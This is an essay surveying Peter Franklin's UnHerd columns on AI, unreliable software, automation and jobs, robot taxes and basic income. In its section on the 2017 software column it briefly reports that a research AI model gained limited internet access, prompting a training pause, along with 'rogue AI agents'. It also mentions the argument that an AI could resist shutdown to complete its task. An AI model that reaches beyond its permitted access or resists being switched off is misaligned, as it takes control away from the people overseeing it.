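# Peter Franklin's UnHerd Columns on AI and the Politics of Technology

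## Who Peter Franklin is and what his technology columns are

Peter Franklin is a British political columnist and the associate editor of UnHerd, a news and opinion website in London. From the autumn of 2017 to the spring of 2019 he wrote for it almost every working day. Technology was one of his regular subjects. He wrote about robots and jobs, driverless cars, and the power of companies such as Amazon and Google, and occasionally about artificial intelligence itself.

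Franklin came to these subjects from politics. According to UnHerd's note on him, he was previously a policy adviser and speechwriter on environmental and social issues. The note doesn't name an employer, so it is unclear from it whether he worked for the Conservative Party, a single politician or someone else.

His connection with ConservativeHome, a website about Conservative politics that supports the party but is independent of it, is on firmer ground. James Forsyth, in *What’s wrong with the right*, a short post for The Spectator, recommended a "hard-hitting" article that Franklin had written there. In it Franklin accused parts of the British right of self-indulgence, hypocrisy and living in the past. Forsyth did not agree with all of it. Some years of goodwill seem to have followed, because ConservativeHome's *Can UnHerd gain moo mentum* (2017), a review of the new site in its first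 days, held that Franklin's presence alone would make UnHerd worth a visit. (The reviewer was praising a past contributor to ConservativeHome on a site that ConservativeHome's own founder had just set up, so a small discount is in order.)

Franklin is easily confused with the historian Peter Frankopan, who also writes about AI for UnHerd.

### UnHerd

Paul Marshall, a hedge fund manager, and Tim Montgomerie, the founder of ConservativeHome and a former comment editor of The Times, started UnHerd in July 2017. Marshall owned it and Montgomerie edited it. According to Prospect's *The Marshall plan*, Marshall stood for Parliament for the centrist SDP-Liberal Alliance in 1987, but by May 2016 he was giving £100,000 to the official Brexit campaign. Before the launch, Freddy Mayhew reported in *News site with focus on global ‘thinking and movements’ recruiting journalists* that the businessman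 Theodore Agnew was also backing the site. Montgomerie told Mayhew that the two backers had secured its core activities for at least four years, and that he hoped it would pay its own way by the fifth.

With that money, Montgomerie could ignore breaking news. He told Mayhew that his staff would not chase it, "because the latest things are rarely the most important", and would instead look "upstream", at what was coming. Jasper Jackson (2017), in *UnHerd’s rejection of the new isn’t as groundbreaking as it seems to think*, was unimpressed. He saw some promise in the venture, but wrote that information overload was an old problem and that Montgomerie was hardly the first to offer a solution.

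The five themes that UnHerd adopted at its launch, which ConservativeHome reprinted, matter more for Franklin's columns. Four concerned neglected regions, religion, the case against despair and the reform of capitalism. The fifth was that the tech industry must not own our futures. So a columnist who wrote about Amazon or robots in UnHerd's first year was following a house brief as well as his own interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each shaped the work. ConservativeHome's reviewer also doubted that the themes were as unheard as the site's name implied, since very few people argue that the tech industry *must* own our futures. The same doubt applies to some of Franklin's columns on that theme.

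Montgomerie left in September 2018. Sally Chatterton succeeded him as editor, and Freddie Sayers, who joined in 2019, is now editor-in-chief.

UnHerd has no common line on AI, and it states in *Our Mission* that its "writers often disagree with each other". Two articles from the autumn of 2026 show this disagreement, though neither is evidence of what Franklin thinks. Kathleen Stock (2026), in *The cult of AI armageddon*, treated warnings of AI catastrophe with suspicion and dwelt on the AI companies' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Tom Ough (2026), in *Do the outages spell an AI apocalypse?*, took the fear seriously and tied a week of American computer failures to a wider trend in advanced AI.

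### The form of the columns

Franklin's early columns were short and frequent. UnHerd lists exactly 100 of them between 21 September 2017 and 20 February 2018, a period of 109 weekdays, counting Christmas. On three of those days he published two. Often a column summarised somebody else's article or book and added Franklin's comments. He was not trying to do original research, which that pace would not have allowed. ConservativeHome called the slot "a Deep End-type column" without explaining the phrase, presumably because its readers already knew a feature of that name.

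The format suited a site that had chosen not to cover news, and it shows in the titles. On 28 and 29 September 2017, Franklin published a two-part response to George Monbiot, the environmental writer and Guardian columnist. A column of 24 November was headed "The argument that robots won't take our jobs isn't all that reassuring", which contains both somebody's argument and a verdict on it. In another, on 14 December, he put the phrase "fully automated luxury communism" in quotation marks and asked whether capitalism had an answer to it.

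Columns of this kind need careful reading because they mix the columnist's claims with other people's. A typical column might contain an economist's forecast, a journalist's argument based on that forecast, and Franklin's opinion of the argument. If the forecast turns out badly wrong, that counts against the economist and probably the journalist, but it counts against Franklin only if he adopted the forecast as his own. Summarising a book fairly, even at length, does not mean endorsing it. Similarly, an insight that a reader credits to Franklin may belong to the author he was summarising.

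Franklin still bears some responsibility for the material he borrows. He chose one piece to share with his readers out of everything published in a given week, and if he repeated a claim without expressing doubt, he lent it some credibility. It is reasonable to attribute to Franklin what he asserts in his own voice, attribute the rest to the people he cites, and treat his silence about a dubious claim as a weaker kind of endorsement.

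The columns' titles are a poor guide to Franklin's views, because headlines are commonly written by editors, not columnists, and are meant to attract clicks. "How robots could set the developing world free" appeared under his name on 5 October 2018 and "Robots will kill us with kindness" on 2 April 2019. The two titles might reflect a single view, a change of mind, or summaries of two other people's books, and a reader can tell which only from the columns themselves. Titles do usually give a column's subject, which is enough for a survey of what he wrote about and when.

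### Five terms

*Artificial intelligence* (AI) means computer systems that do tasks people think require human intelligence, such as recognising a face or holding a conversation. *Machine learning* is the method behind most current AI, in which engineers build software by fitting it to data instead of writing every rule by hand. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whether from AI or another source, such as an engineered disease. *Automation* is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do.

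Automation is much the oldest and broadest of these ideas. A mechanical loom automates weaving without any AI, but in public arguments about "robots" in the late 2010s, people often conflated the two.

### What the archive holds

UnHerd's listings of Franklin's columns together contain 440 distinct entries from September 2017 to February 2022. The table sorts them by period. Its last column gives a rough count of titles that plainly concern computing: robots, automation, AI, driverless cars, the internet, smartphones, digital surveillance or the technology companies. Another person would count a few titles differently in every row, and a column's subject isn't always clear from its title.

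| Period | Columns listed | Titles on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2017 to 20 February 2018 | 100 | about 26 |
| 21 February to 6 July 2018 | 94 | about 20 |
| 19 July to 19 December 2018 | 100 | about 15 |
| 20 December 2018 to 30 May 2019 | 94 | about 10 |
| 2 April to 9 October 2020 | 25 | 1 |
| 8 July 2021 to 16 February 2022 | 27 | 0 |

In the first five months, roughly one column in four was about computing. UnHerd's list for that period includes "Taxing robots: a 20th century solution to a 21st century problem" (3 October 2017), "It won't be computers that kill us. It'll be the software" (11 October 2017) and "What you need to learn about machine learning" (13 December 2017), along with pieces on driverless cars, Amazon and the taxation of technology companies. His other recurring subjects were housing, China, religion, marriage, populism and the countryside.

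Franklin continued to write often about the subject through the first half of 2018. His columns that year covered Europe's place in the race to become "the AI superpower" (29 March), "deep fake" imagery in politics (4 June) and whether readers would trust a robot to build their house (4 July). They also included "Facial recognition systems will imprison us all" (10 September) and "Why we must suppress technological progress" (17 October). By the spring of 2019, the subject's share of his columns had fallen to about a tenth. Columns from early 2019 include "No, computers haven't learned how to cheat" (21 January) and "The consequences of cosy AI collusion" (7 February).

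AI appears less often across the whole archive than a reader might expect. Of the 440 titles, two contain the abbreviation "AI" and nine mention robots. None contains the word "superintelligence" or the phrase "existential risk".

After that, Franklin's listed columns drop to about one a week, and almost none are about technology. UnHerd lists 25 between April and October 2020, mostly on Covid, housing and the Conservatives, with a single title on the technology industry, "Why the future of tech is trad not rad" (1 September). It lists 27 from July 2021 to February 2022. Seven of these have Boris Johnson, then prime minister, in the title, and many of the others concern Brexit, France, Germany or the European Union. Judging by their titles, the closest to a technology column is one about Richard Branson and space.

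We can only guess why Franklin moved on from technology. The timing doesn't fit well with Montgomerie's departure, although the theme about the tech industry was his. The share of computing titles was already falling before September 2018, and Franklin kept writing daily, with a fair number of technology columns, for at least eight months afterwards. The pandemic and the turmoil in the Conservative Party gave him plenty of other material, and he had less room for technology once he went from five columns a week to one.

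The archive also has gaps. Franklin's slot was already running when ConservativeHome reviewed the site in July 2017, but the listings begin on 21 September, so they miss his first two months. They also skip twelve days in July 2018 and a much longer period from 31 May 2019 to 1 April 2020, when all or most of the drop in technology columns must have happened. UnHerd's newsroom page, a stream of posts by several writers, has eight by Franklin from within that longer gap, dated between 2 and 16 September 2019. They include "Calm down, 'deepfake' news is not here yet" (13 September). If he kept posting there, and if the later author listings omit such posts, the weekly pace in the table understates how much he wrote and perhaps how often he wrote about technology.

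The listings have another gap from 10 October 2020 to 7 July 2021, and they end on 16 February 2022. All 440 columns predate OpenAI's November 2022 release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public.

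## The 2017 column on AI fears and unreliable software

"It won't be computers that kill us. It'll be the software" appeared on UnHerd on 11 October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. About two-fifths of the column's roughly 600 words are quoted from a single magazine article. Franklin opened by asking what Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin have in common, and answered that all three worry about AI.

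Franklin gave each worry one sentence. Putin's was that whoever masters AI will control the world, which is a worry about rival governments, though for Putin it may have been an ambition. The other was that AI systems might "get ideas above their station" and take over by themselves. Franklin didn't attribute this second worry to anyone, though Hawking and Musk had both voiced it in public, and he didn't say whether he believed it. His jokey wording suggests that he wasn't very worried, but tone is weak evidence of what he believed.

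Some AI researchers were already worried about AI in 2017, but Franklin's three examples of worried people were a physicist, a businessman and a president, so a reader might have concluded that only famous outsiders shared the fear. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, have since become worried too.

Franklin then turned to "a more immediate concern", which he took from *The Coming Software Apocalypse*, a long article in The Atlantic by Somers (2017). Software already runs cars, power stations and military networks, and people don't fully control it. The reason is that it's a mess, not that it has developed a mind of its own. Franklin spent the rest of the column explaining how it got that way.

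### Why nobody can test it all

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had studied software safety for 35 years, told Somers that engineers used to test electromechanical systems "exhaustively" because they could think through every state a machine might get into. Somers illustrated this with railway interlocking, which prevents dangerous combinations of signals and track. A few sheets of paper could describe the whole system, and engineers could run real trains against each configuration. Franklin left out this example, which is a pity because it makes the point easy to see.

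A railway junction might have one set of points, which lie either straight or diverging, and two signals, which each show either stop or clear. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The interlocking lets the first signal show clear only when the points lie straight, and the second only when they diverge. This leaves four permitted states, which a crew could test in a morning.

In general, *n* independent on/off settings give 2ⁿ states, and each extra setting doubles the work.

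| Settings (*n*) | States (2ⁿ) | Time needed at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 34 years |
| 64 | about 18 billion billion | 585 billion years |

A modern computer commonly uses 64 on/off settings to store a whole number. Testing every possible value of one such number would take 585 years, even at a billion tests a second. A car contains roughly 100 million lines of code.

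The same arithmetic applies to hardware. An old telephone exchange had thousands of relays, and nobody tried every combination of those either, so Leveson's contrast is a little too simple. Software made it cheaper to add another setting. A relay costs money and takes up room, whereas a line of code costs almost nothing and takes up no visible space, so programs tend to keep growing. Franklin quoted Somers on this at length, along with Leveson's remark that engineers are attempting to build systems "beyond our ability to intellectually manage".

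Good testing doesn't require checking every state, only the ones that matter, but it is hard to guess which those are. Somers began his article with a failure of America's 911 emergency line in April 2014. A server in Colorado kept a running count of the calls it had routed, and its programmers had capped the count at a number in the millions. When the count passed the cap, the server rejected new calls. All of Washington State lost the service for six hours, and the fault affected dispatch centres serving 11 million people across several states. Changing one number fixed the fault. A single test just above the cap would probably have exposed it, but the programmers hadn't foreseen the problem. Leveson told Somers that serious failures come from requirements, meaning what people ask the software to do, and seldom from coding errors.

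This also explains a sentence that Franklin quoted without much comment, about safety engineering dating from just after the Second World War. Engineers at the time made each part reliable and added spares, such as a second engine. But software doesn't wear out, and a second copy has the same mistake. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gave the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

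### What Franklin added and what he left out

Most of this is Somers and Leveson. Franklin's own contributions are a comparison and a complaint.

The comparison is with the drawings of William Heath Robinson and, in America, Rube Goldberg, who devised absurd contraptions that use as many parts as possible to achieve as little as possible. Franklin wrote that in serious mechanical engineering such over-elaboration is easy to spot, so engineers design it out, but in software it can go unnoticed. The comparison is a good one, and Leveson later complained in similar terms about "gratuitous complexity" in modern systems. But over-elaboration is only part of the trouble. The Mars lander didn't have this problem, since cutting the engines on landing is a sensible thing for software to do.

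Franklin suggested that so many government IT projects fail because software allows endless tinkering by any number of people, none of whom can see the bigger picture. He named no project and gave no failure rate, though as a former policy adviser he may have had some examples in mind. But the emergency-call server belonged to a private contractor, and a problem that also affects private software can't explain why government projects in particular go wrong. Leveson gives him some support, since she holds that major losses owe at least as much to management and organisation as to technology. However, her explanation differs from the invisibility of code and is probably a better one for Whitehall.

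In one passage that Franklin borrowed, Somers compared programming with building a bridge out of popsicle sticks, where the builder can at least see the sticks and touch the glue. Somers was describing a problem that John Resig, who worked on programming lessons at the online school Khan Academy, had noticed among students. Franklin put the verbs into the present tense and used the passage to support a claim about professional engineers. This did little harm, because Somers also reported that Chris Granger watched people write code at Microsoft for six weeks and concluded that they, too, were running the program in their heads.

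The larger omission is the remedies, which take up about half of the Atlantic article. In model-based design, engineers draw a diagram of the states a system may be in, such as "door open", "door closed" and "moving" for a lift, and the permitted moves between them. A computer then generates the code from the diagram. One family of such tools produced nearly all the safety-critical code on the Airbus A380. Another remedy is TLA+, a language invented by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. An engineer writes a short description of a program's logic and a rule it must never break, for instance that nobody can withdraw the same money twice from a cash machine. A computer then checks the description exhaustively. This gets round the problem of 2ⁿ by making *n* smaller, because the computer checks a compact model of the design instead of millions of lines of finished code. Engineers at Amazon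 used TLA+ to find critical bugs in the company's main storage service.

These methods can prove that a design obeys its rules, but somebody still has to choose the right rules. Even so, the advocates whom Somers interviewed believe that the industry already knows how to make complex software reliable and mostly chooses not to. Leveson thinks much the same, at least about conventional software. She wrote that the Space Shuttle's flight software had so few errors that today's general unreliability is "technically not necessary". Franklin gave his readers the diagnosis without any of this. He closed by asking what could possibly go wrong, and made a bad habit of the software industry seem almost inevitable.

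The column also doesn't mention any deaths, despite its headline. Somers reported that a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that Leveson had investigated, killed six patients. Somers also reported a passenger's death in a 2007 crash. A jury held Toyota responsible for the crash after an expert witness testified about faults in the car's software.

### Whether the nearer danger answers the later one

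Franklin moved from AI takeover to faulty software without giving any reason to dismiss the takeover. "More immediate" describes only timing, so it doesn't show that a takeover won't happen later. The headline does rule out one danger in favour of the other, but an editor may well have written it. The text supports only the weaker claim that bad software deserves attention now, whatever one thinks about the later risks of AI.

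That weaker claim has held up well. In July 2024 a bug in a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike knocked out millions of computers. Skidelsky (2024), in *Letter to the TLS on AI 22nd of July*, listed the cancelled flights, postponed hospital operations and frozen supply chains, and was reminded of E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a civilisation that depends wholly on a machine dies when the machine breaks down. Edge's *A Crisis of Control*, a short essay on "mindless machines", describes an earlier case, an automated trading program that the Wall Street firm Knight Capital switched on one morning in August 2012. The program, which like the CrowdStrike update had no ambitions of its own, cost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour.

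But Franklin treated messy software and AI as alternatives, and AI is software. Leveson's reasons for distrusting complicated programs seem to apply to it even more strongly. People write the rules of a conventional program, even if there are too many for anyone to follow. In machine learning, training sets a huge number of numerical values, and engineers can't simply read off from them how the system will behave in a new situation. Somers's remedies are also of limited use here. They start from an exact statement of what the program should do, and engineers often use machine learning for jobs where nobody can write that statement, such as recognising a face.

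Leveson drew the conclusion herself two years after the column. She called AI "unassurable", wanted it kept out of the systems that command nuclear weapons, and did not expect new methods to make it trustworthy in the foreseeable future.

Leveson was writing about accidents, however, and software that doesn't work properly seems unlikely to take over the world. People who fear superintelligence mostly fear a system that works extremely well at the wrong task. The emergency-call server shows on a small scale how the two fears connect, because it ran exactly as its programmers had written it, and they had made a mistake. A far more capable system with equally faulty instructions would carry them out more effectively and might be harder to stop. Leveson's point therefore supports one part of the case for concern, that people may misstate what they want from a powerful AI and fail to discover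 the mistake by testing. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build a superintelligence, or that such a mistake would destroy humanity rather than just a spacecraft.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took the opposite side in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). He argued that AI never had to evolve, and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. This is quite a good reply to the takeover that Franklin joked about, but a weaker one to Leveson's worry, since the Mars lander had no instincts either. A standard rejoinder to LeCun is that a system could resist being switched off without any survival instinct, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

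Franklin's contrast between unreliable software and uncontrolled AI was reasonable in 2017, but events in 2026 have made it harder to maintain. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. The incident fits both of Franklin's categories, because the software that its makers did not fully control, as Somers had warned, was an AI. It does not show that AI threatens human extinction, nor does it settle whether the model had anything resembling a motive. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), a conversation that also covers what recent incidents with rogue AI agents did and did not show, Kaplan says he still thinks the "doomers"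 are wrong.

### Franklin's other columns on AI

UnHerd published his "What you need to learn about machine learning" on 13 December 2017, two months after the software column. UnHerd's list of AI articles includes five of his titles from 2019: "Why the Matrix needs humans" (26 April), "Will the internet reawaken the dead?" (15 May), "How AI will terminate us" (11 June), "We aren't getting the best from our brains" (17 September) and "How the West is winning Chinese talent" (7 October).

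The April column is probably the same piece as UnHerd's *Ruled by AI* (2019), which dates from that month and also refers to *The Matrix*, the film about humans enslaved by machines. Bloomberg had reported that Amazon employees listen to some of the recordings made by Alexa, the company's voice assistant. Franklin pointed out that a smart speaker is supposed to listen. He quoted Amazon's assurance that its staff annotate only a tiny sample and have no direct access to identifying information, then directed readers to a follow-up report as a caution. He wrote that UnHerd was critical of the big technology companies, but that he saw no cause for panic on this issue, "yet". The remark was about privacy, so it doesn't apply to superintelligence or extinction.

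Franklin wrote none of the 12 newest articles that UnHerd has tagged "ai", which date from May to September 2026. No column by him on ChatGPT, AI hype, extinction warnings or superintelligence has turned up since ChatGPT's release, and nothing else establishes his current view of AI risk.

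## The columns on robots, jobs and basic income

Franklin wrote much more about robots taking jobs than about AI taking over. UnHerd published his fullest treatment, "Are humans heading for the knacker's yard?", on 4 March 2020. It is a long review of *A World Without Work* by the economist Daniel Susskind. A knacker's yard is where worn-out horses are slaughtered, and Susskind had compared human workers with the horses that motor vehicles replaced in cities. Franklin rejected the comparison, though two years earlier he had expected automation to end "millions of jobs". No later column of his on AI and jobs has turned up.

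### Susskind's argument

Susskind predicts technological unemployment, meaning lasting job loss caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears. In his account, machines substitute for people by doing tasks that employers used to pay people to do, but they also complement people by making them more productive at the tasks they keep, which raises demand for their labour. So far the complementing effect has been stronger, and Franklin could point out that there had never been as many jobs as in early 2020.

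The balance can tip the other way in a single industry. According to strategy+business' *A brave new workless world*, Susskind cites British farming, where output has risen almost fivefold in 150 years while the number of workers has fallen. If output grows fivefold, employment still falls when the labour needed per unit of output drops by more than four-fifths. People who left the land could find other work, but Susskind fears that machines will increasingly be better at that work too.

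Economists used to think that most workers had some protection from this, because most jobs include some non-routine tasks. Somebody can write down instructions for a routine task, such as operating a supermarket till, but not for a non-routine one, such as cutting hair. But nobody can write down how to become a chess grandmaster, and the AI system AlphaZero taught itself to play better than any of them. Susskind concludes that AI can turn non-routine tasks into routine ones, and that it doesn't matter whether the machine has a mind. He pictures the economy as a pit of balls, blue for the tasks that people do best and red for those that suit machines. He thinks some balls will stay blue, but too few to give everyone a job.

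### Franklin's reply

Franklin's best point is that machines have been taking over non-routine tasks for a very long time. He once had a colleague who could draw a near-perfect square freehand, which is a rare gift, but anybody can draw one with a plastic ruler. If the process is that old and people still have jobs, Susskind needs to explain what AI changes. Franklin thought Susskind had to show that machines were taking over tasks faster than ever before, and that he hadn't done so.

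That is a fair demand, but it doesn't refute Susskind. A ruler only draws straight lines, so it leaves the draughtsman plenty of other work, but a technology that takes over many kinds of task at once leaves him less. Franklin didn't believe that AI was such a technology. He wrote that creativity requires consciousness, and that success in games and pattern recognition was no reason to expect success in "most other domains of human endeavour". This argument has held up poorly, because AI can now do some software design, which doesn't have fixed rules as chess does. beSpacific's *The Worst-Case Future for White-Collar Workers*, an extract from an Atlantic article of February 2026, describes two television reporters with no engineering experience who used AI to build a copy of a commercial workflow-management platform in less than an hour.

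The appeal to consciousness was weak even in 2020. Franklin wrote that when a person and a machine produce comparable work, the difference between the inputs is still "all-important". That may be true for somebody buying a painting, but an employer who needs the accounts done is paying for the accounts. Franklin also asked why consciousness would have evolved if mindless processing were enough. But a machine may not need whatever an animal needed, as chess programs had already shown. One of his own examples supports Susskind. No robot can knock on a door, talk its way in and find the right cupboard, but smart meters replaced human meter readers by making those skills unnecessary.

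Franklin did better with the economic evidence. If AI were transforming work, he argued, employment should be falling and productivity growing much faster, and in 2020 economists could see neither. American figures support him: MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where Are the Robots?* puts labour productivity growth below 1% a year between 2010 and 2019, against 3% from 1995 to 2005. He added that the washing machine and the refrigerator had changed his grandmothers' lives more than any recent invention had changed his, and asked why we are still doing the ironing. (Ironing at home is a poor guide to employment, since hardly anyone gets paid for it.)

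However, his test could miss a good deal of harm, because machines can hurt workers without reducing the total number of jobs. In a lecture at Gresham College, Susskind (2025) argued that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were wrong about mass unemployment but had legitimate grievances, because the new machines held down pay, made work worse and turned skilled crafts into low-skilled labour.

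### The earlier columns on jobs

Franklin had described this kind of harm himself in a column that UnHerd published on 8 November 2017, drawing on Sheelah Kolhatkar's report for The New Yorker from a furniture plant. Workers there used to follow a long list of assembly steps, picking out the right bolts and screws and fitting them in order. Now a computerised workstation dictated each step and wouldn't let them continue until they had done it correctly. Kolhatkar reported that some people call such workers "meat robots".

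Franklin used this to argue that skilled jobs will be automated first. Suppose a machine costs £30,000 a year and could replace either a worker paid £20,000 or one paid £50,000. Replacing the first loses £10,000 a year, and replacing the second saves £20,000. The reasoning holds if the machine costs about the same in both jobs, but often it won't, because skilled work tends to be harder to automate.

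He took his figures from Kolhatkar too. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007, jobs and pay declined in local job markets in the United States where industrial robots were concentrated. The average American manufacturing worker earned 9% less in 2015 than in 1973, while the economy grew by 200%, though Kolhatkar blamed globalisation as well as technology. Franklin concluded that stronger unions, controls on migrant labour and import barriers would all fail, because anything that raises wages also raises the reward for automating. He thought training had the same drawback, unless it prepared people for work that robots would be unable to do in the next couple of decades. He didn't think the "meat robots" were safe either. The most agile robot could pick up an unfamiliar object only 90% of the time, but he expected researchers to solve this and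 all-robot production lines to become the norm.

"The full effects of automation will be way more disruptive than globalisation" followed on 17 November, and "The argument that robots won't take our jobs isn't all that reassuring" on 24 November. On 19 December, in a column on how to save a career from the robots, Franklin asked which skills would stay in demand after the "impending jobocalypse". He looked for clues in a Boston Globe essay by Alan Wirzbicki about preserving old technologies such as 70-millimetre film. Wirzbicki wrote that the newest skills may be the most likely to vanish, because enthusiasts can keep a traditional craft going but may find recent technology too complex.

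In an UnHerd column published on 20 February 2018, Franklin discussed a side effect of these forecasts on American trucking. Conor Sen had written for Bloomberg that trucks carry 70% of the country's freight by weight, and that the industry was short of drivers. Employment in trucking had returned to its 2006 peak by the middle of 2015 but had barely changed since. Sen argued that people won't spend weeks training for a licence when everybody says that trucks will soon drive themselves. Franklin saw a vicious circle, in which talk of automation deters recruits and the resulting shortage gives firms more reason to automate. He thought this could end only with the loss of those "millions of jobs", but he gave no date, so his prediction can't yet be shown to be wrong.

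He closed by reminding Donald Trump, who had courted the truckers, that robots, unlike the people they displace, can't vote. In an interview with the economist Carl Frey, the New Statesman described two almost identical maps from his research, one showing the districts that swung most towards Trump and the other showing those with the most industrial robots. The similarity alone doesn't prove that the robots caused the swing.

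Franklin may have begun to change his mind by 2019. An UnHerd column, apparently from that year, compares people who expect a jobless future with the citizens in C. P. Cavafy's poem "Waiting for the Barbarians", who half want the invaders to come. Its authorship is unconfirmed, but it has the form of a Franklin column and anticipates part of his case against Susskind. America lost nearly 6 million factory jobs in the 2000s, a third of the total. Factory output still seemed to have grown substantially, so automation looked like the obvious cause. But Gwynn Guilford of Quartz had found that much of this growth was a statistical effect. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output, so measured output can rise a lot even when factories make few extra machines. Without that adjustment, manufacturing had automated at about the same pace as the rest of the private sector. The columnist therefore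 put more of the blame on China and offshoring.

These columns can be read as consistent, though reconciling everything in them would be a stretch. Automation can end millions of jobs without causing technological unemployment if new jobs appear, and as early as October 2017 Franklin doubted that robots would sweep people out of the labour market "anytime soon".

 

In the November 2017 column, Franklin left people to "fight for what's left", and his argument against training holds only if the complementing force is weak. Yet in 2020 he relied on that force. He also treated similar evidence differently in the review, where he blamed factory job losses on outsourcing, offshoring and immigration, and wrote that Susskind had no "killer facts" because none existed yet. But Susskind does cite a study, as strategy+business reported, which found that one new robot per 1,000 workers cut 5.6 jobs.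 This is apparently the research by Acemoglu and Restrepo that Franklin had quoted without objection in 2017. Franklin should have addressed it, even though a study of industrial robots can't establish that AI is transforming the economy.

### Robot taxes and free money

Franklin discussed a robot tax in an UnHerd column on 3 October 2017, after Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, called for one. The case for the tax is that robots pay no income tax, so when they replace workers, a government loses revenue while its benefit bill rises. Franklin sided with John Bull, a writer for the accountancy body ICAEW, who objected that robots are only equipment. Franklin wrote that taxing one makes no more sense than taxing a forklift truck or a Corby trouser press. Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, had already made much the same objection, using the example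 of kiosks that dispense boarding passes.

Summers was answering Bill Gates, whose case for a robot tax doesn't depend on treating robots as people. In Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, Gates proposed the tax to slow automation temporarily and fund other kinds of employment. His reason, Fortune (2017) reported, was that he expected the kind of job displacement that had been spread over the twentieth century to be concentrated in the next 20 years.

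Bull opposed a robot tax, but his observation that most G20 countries tax company profits at a lower rate than labour supports another argument for one. Suppose a worker costs £30,000 plus £3,000 in payroll tax, and a machine that does the same job costs £32,000. The firm will buy the machine, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax. A robot tax could correct this. Cutting payroll taxes, an alternative included in a 2017 survey of the debate by the think tank Bruegel, could also correct it, and officials wouldn't have to define a robot.

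Franklin's own proposal was meant for an economy that robots had completely taken over. He thought the government wouldn't need to raise taxes, because it could create money, spend some of it and distribute the rest to replace lost wages. Normally this would cause inflation, because people would have more money to spend on the same quantity of goods, but Franklin reckoned that robots could produce enough extra goods to meet the demand. Robots can't produce more land, though, so much of the new money might end up in rents and house prices. Bull had mentioned a land value tax, which would help with that, but Franklin didn't take it up. His proposal also offers little to a half-automated economy, where tax receipts might already be falling while inflation is still a danger.

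The money in this proposal closely resembles a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Yet 15 days later, on 18 October, Franklin warned UnHerd's readers about UBI. He considered it unaffordable in today's world, but necessary and feasible if machines did most of the work. He worried about its effect on political rights, drawing on a 2017 Quillette article by Shai Shapira. Shapira argued that governments grant rights to people whose economic contribution they need, and that the ruler of an oil state needs only a few guards at the wells. He listed 15 countries where fuels made up at least half of merchandise exports, few of them democracies. Franklin acknowledged Norway as an exception, but pointed out that it was a democracy long before it had an oil industry.

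Norway may matter more than he allowed. If democracy survives a windfall in countries that were already democratic, established democracies have less to fear from UBI. Norway isn't a complete test, though, because most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay tax. A bigger difficulty is that Shapira's argument is really about automation. If machines do all the work, a government no longer needs its citizens' labour whether or not it pays them an income, and refusing to pay them would only make them poorer.

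The Citizen's Basic Income Trust, in a reply to Shapira, disputed the assumption that people with a basic income would withdraw from economic life. It cited research showing that Alaska's dividend from its oil fund had increased employment. It also pointed to means-tested benefits, which shrink as a person earns more. Someone who loses 60p of benefit for each extra £1 has little reason to work longer, and a basic income that replaced such benefits would remove that penalty. This is a good reply for an economy with plenty of jobs, but it doesn't address Franklin's scenario, in which there are hardly any.

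Franklin returned to the subject in "Never mind UBI (Universal Basic Income), what we need is UBV (Universal Basic Vegetables)" on 8 February 2018 and, according to UnHerd's list, in "You can keep your free money" on 13 May 2019.

Franklin's column of 14 December 2017 was about "fully automated luxury communism", the idea that machines could abolish both work and scarcity. He probably also wrote UnHerd's 2019 review of Aaron Bastani's book of that name. The reviewer called Bastani wrong "in an interesting way" and added that this was more than could be said for Bastani's critics. Franklin ended the Susskind review with nearly the same joke.

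Bastani argues that production for profit breaks down when goods become abundant. The reviewer gave lighting as a counterexample. An hour of bright artificial light cost about $150 in 1800, in today's prices, and 5 cents by the end of the twentieth century, yet companies still make lights at a profit. This answers Bastani's argument about cheap goods but not his argument about the end of paid work, because the lighting companies' customers have wages. The reviewer didn't expect paid work to end, predicting that AI systems would be "specific and multiple, not general and singular" and would make workers more productive instead of replacing them. The reviewer was right that there would be many AI systems, but the leading ones are now general-purpose.

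### The evidence from 2026

Franklin's 2020 test was whether employment was falling, and by 2026 there were signs of it in some kinds of work. The Atlantic article that beSpacific excerpted reported sharp rises in joblessness in occupations that AI could automate. It also gave recent examples of businesses cutting staff as they deployed AI, including 700 dismissals at the law firm Baker McKenzie.

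Layoffs at a few named firms can't show what is happening across a whole economy. Ramoff (2026), an intern at the consultancy Oxford Economics, reported in a blog post, *The work AI can’t do (but I can)*, that the firm wasn't seeing meaningful job losses from AI, though she and her friends were worried about finding work.

Neither source reports lasting job loss across the economy, so Franklin's doubts about mass joblessness have held up so far, though his reasons for them have not. His 2017 claim that skilled jobs would go first has a mixed record. According to beSpacific, Americans with a bachelor's degree now make up a record quarter of the unemployed, and high-school graduates are finding jobs faster than college graduates. Well over a quarter of American workers have degrees, so the first figure is less alarming than it sounds. The second fits Franklin's claim better. But he expected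 employers to automate the best-paid work first, and the cutbacks that worried Ramoff began with entry-level jobs, which are usually the lowest-paid in an office.

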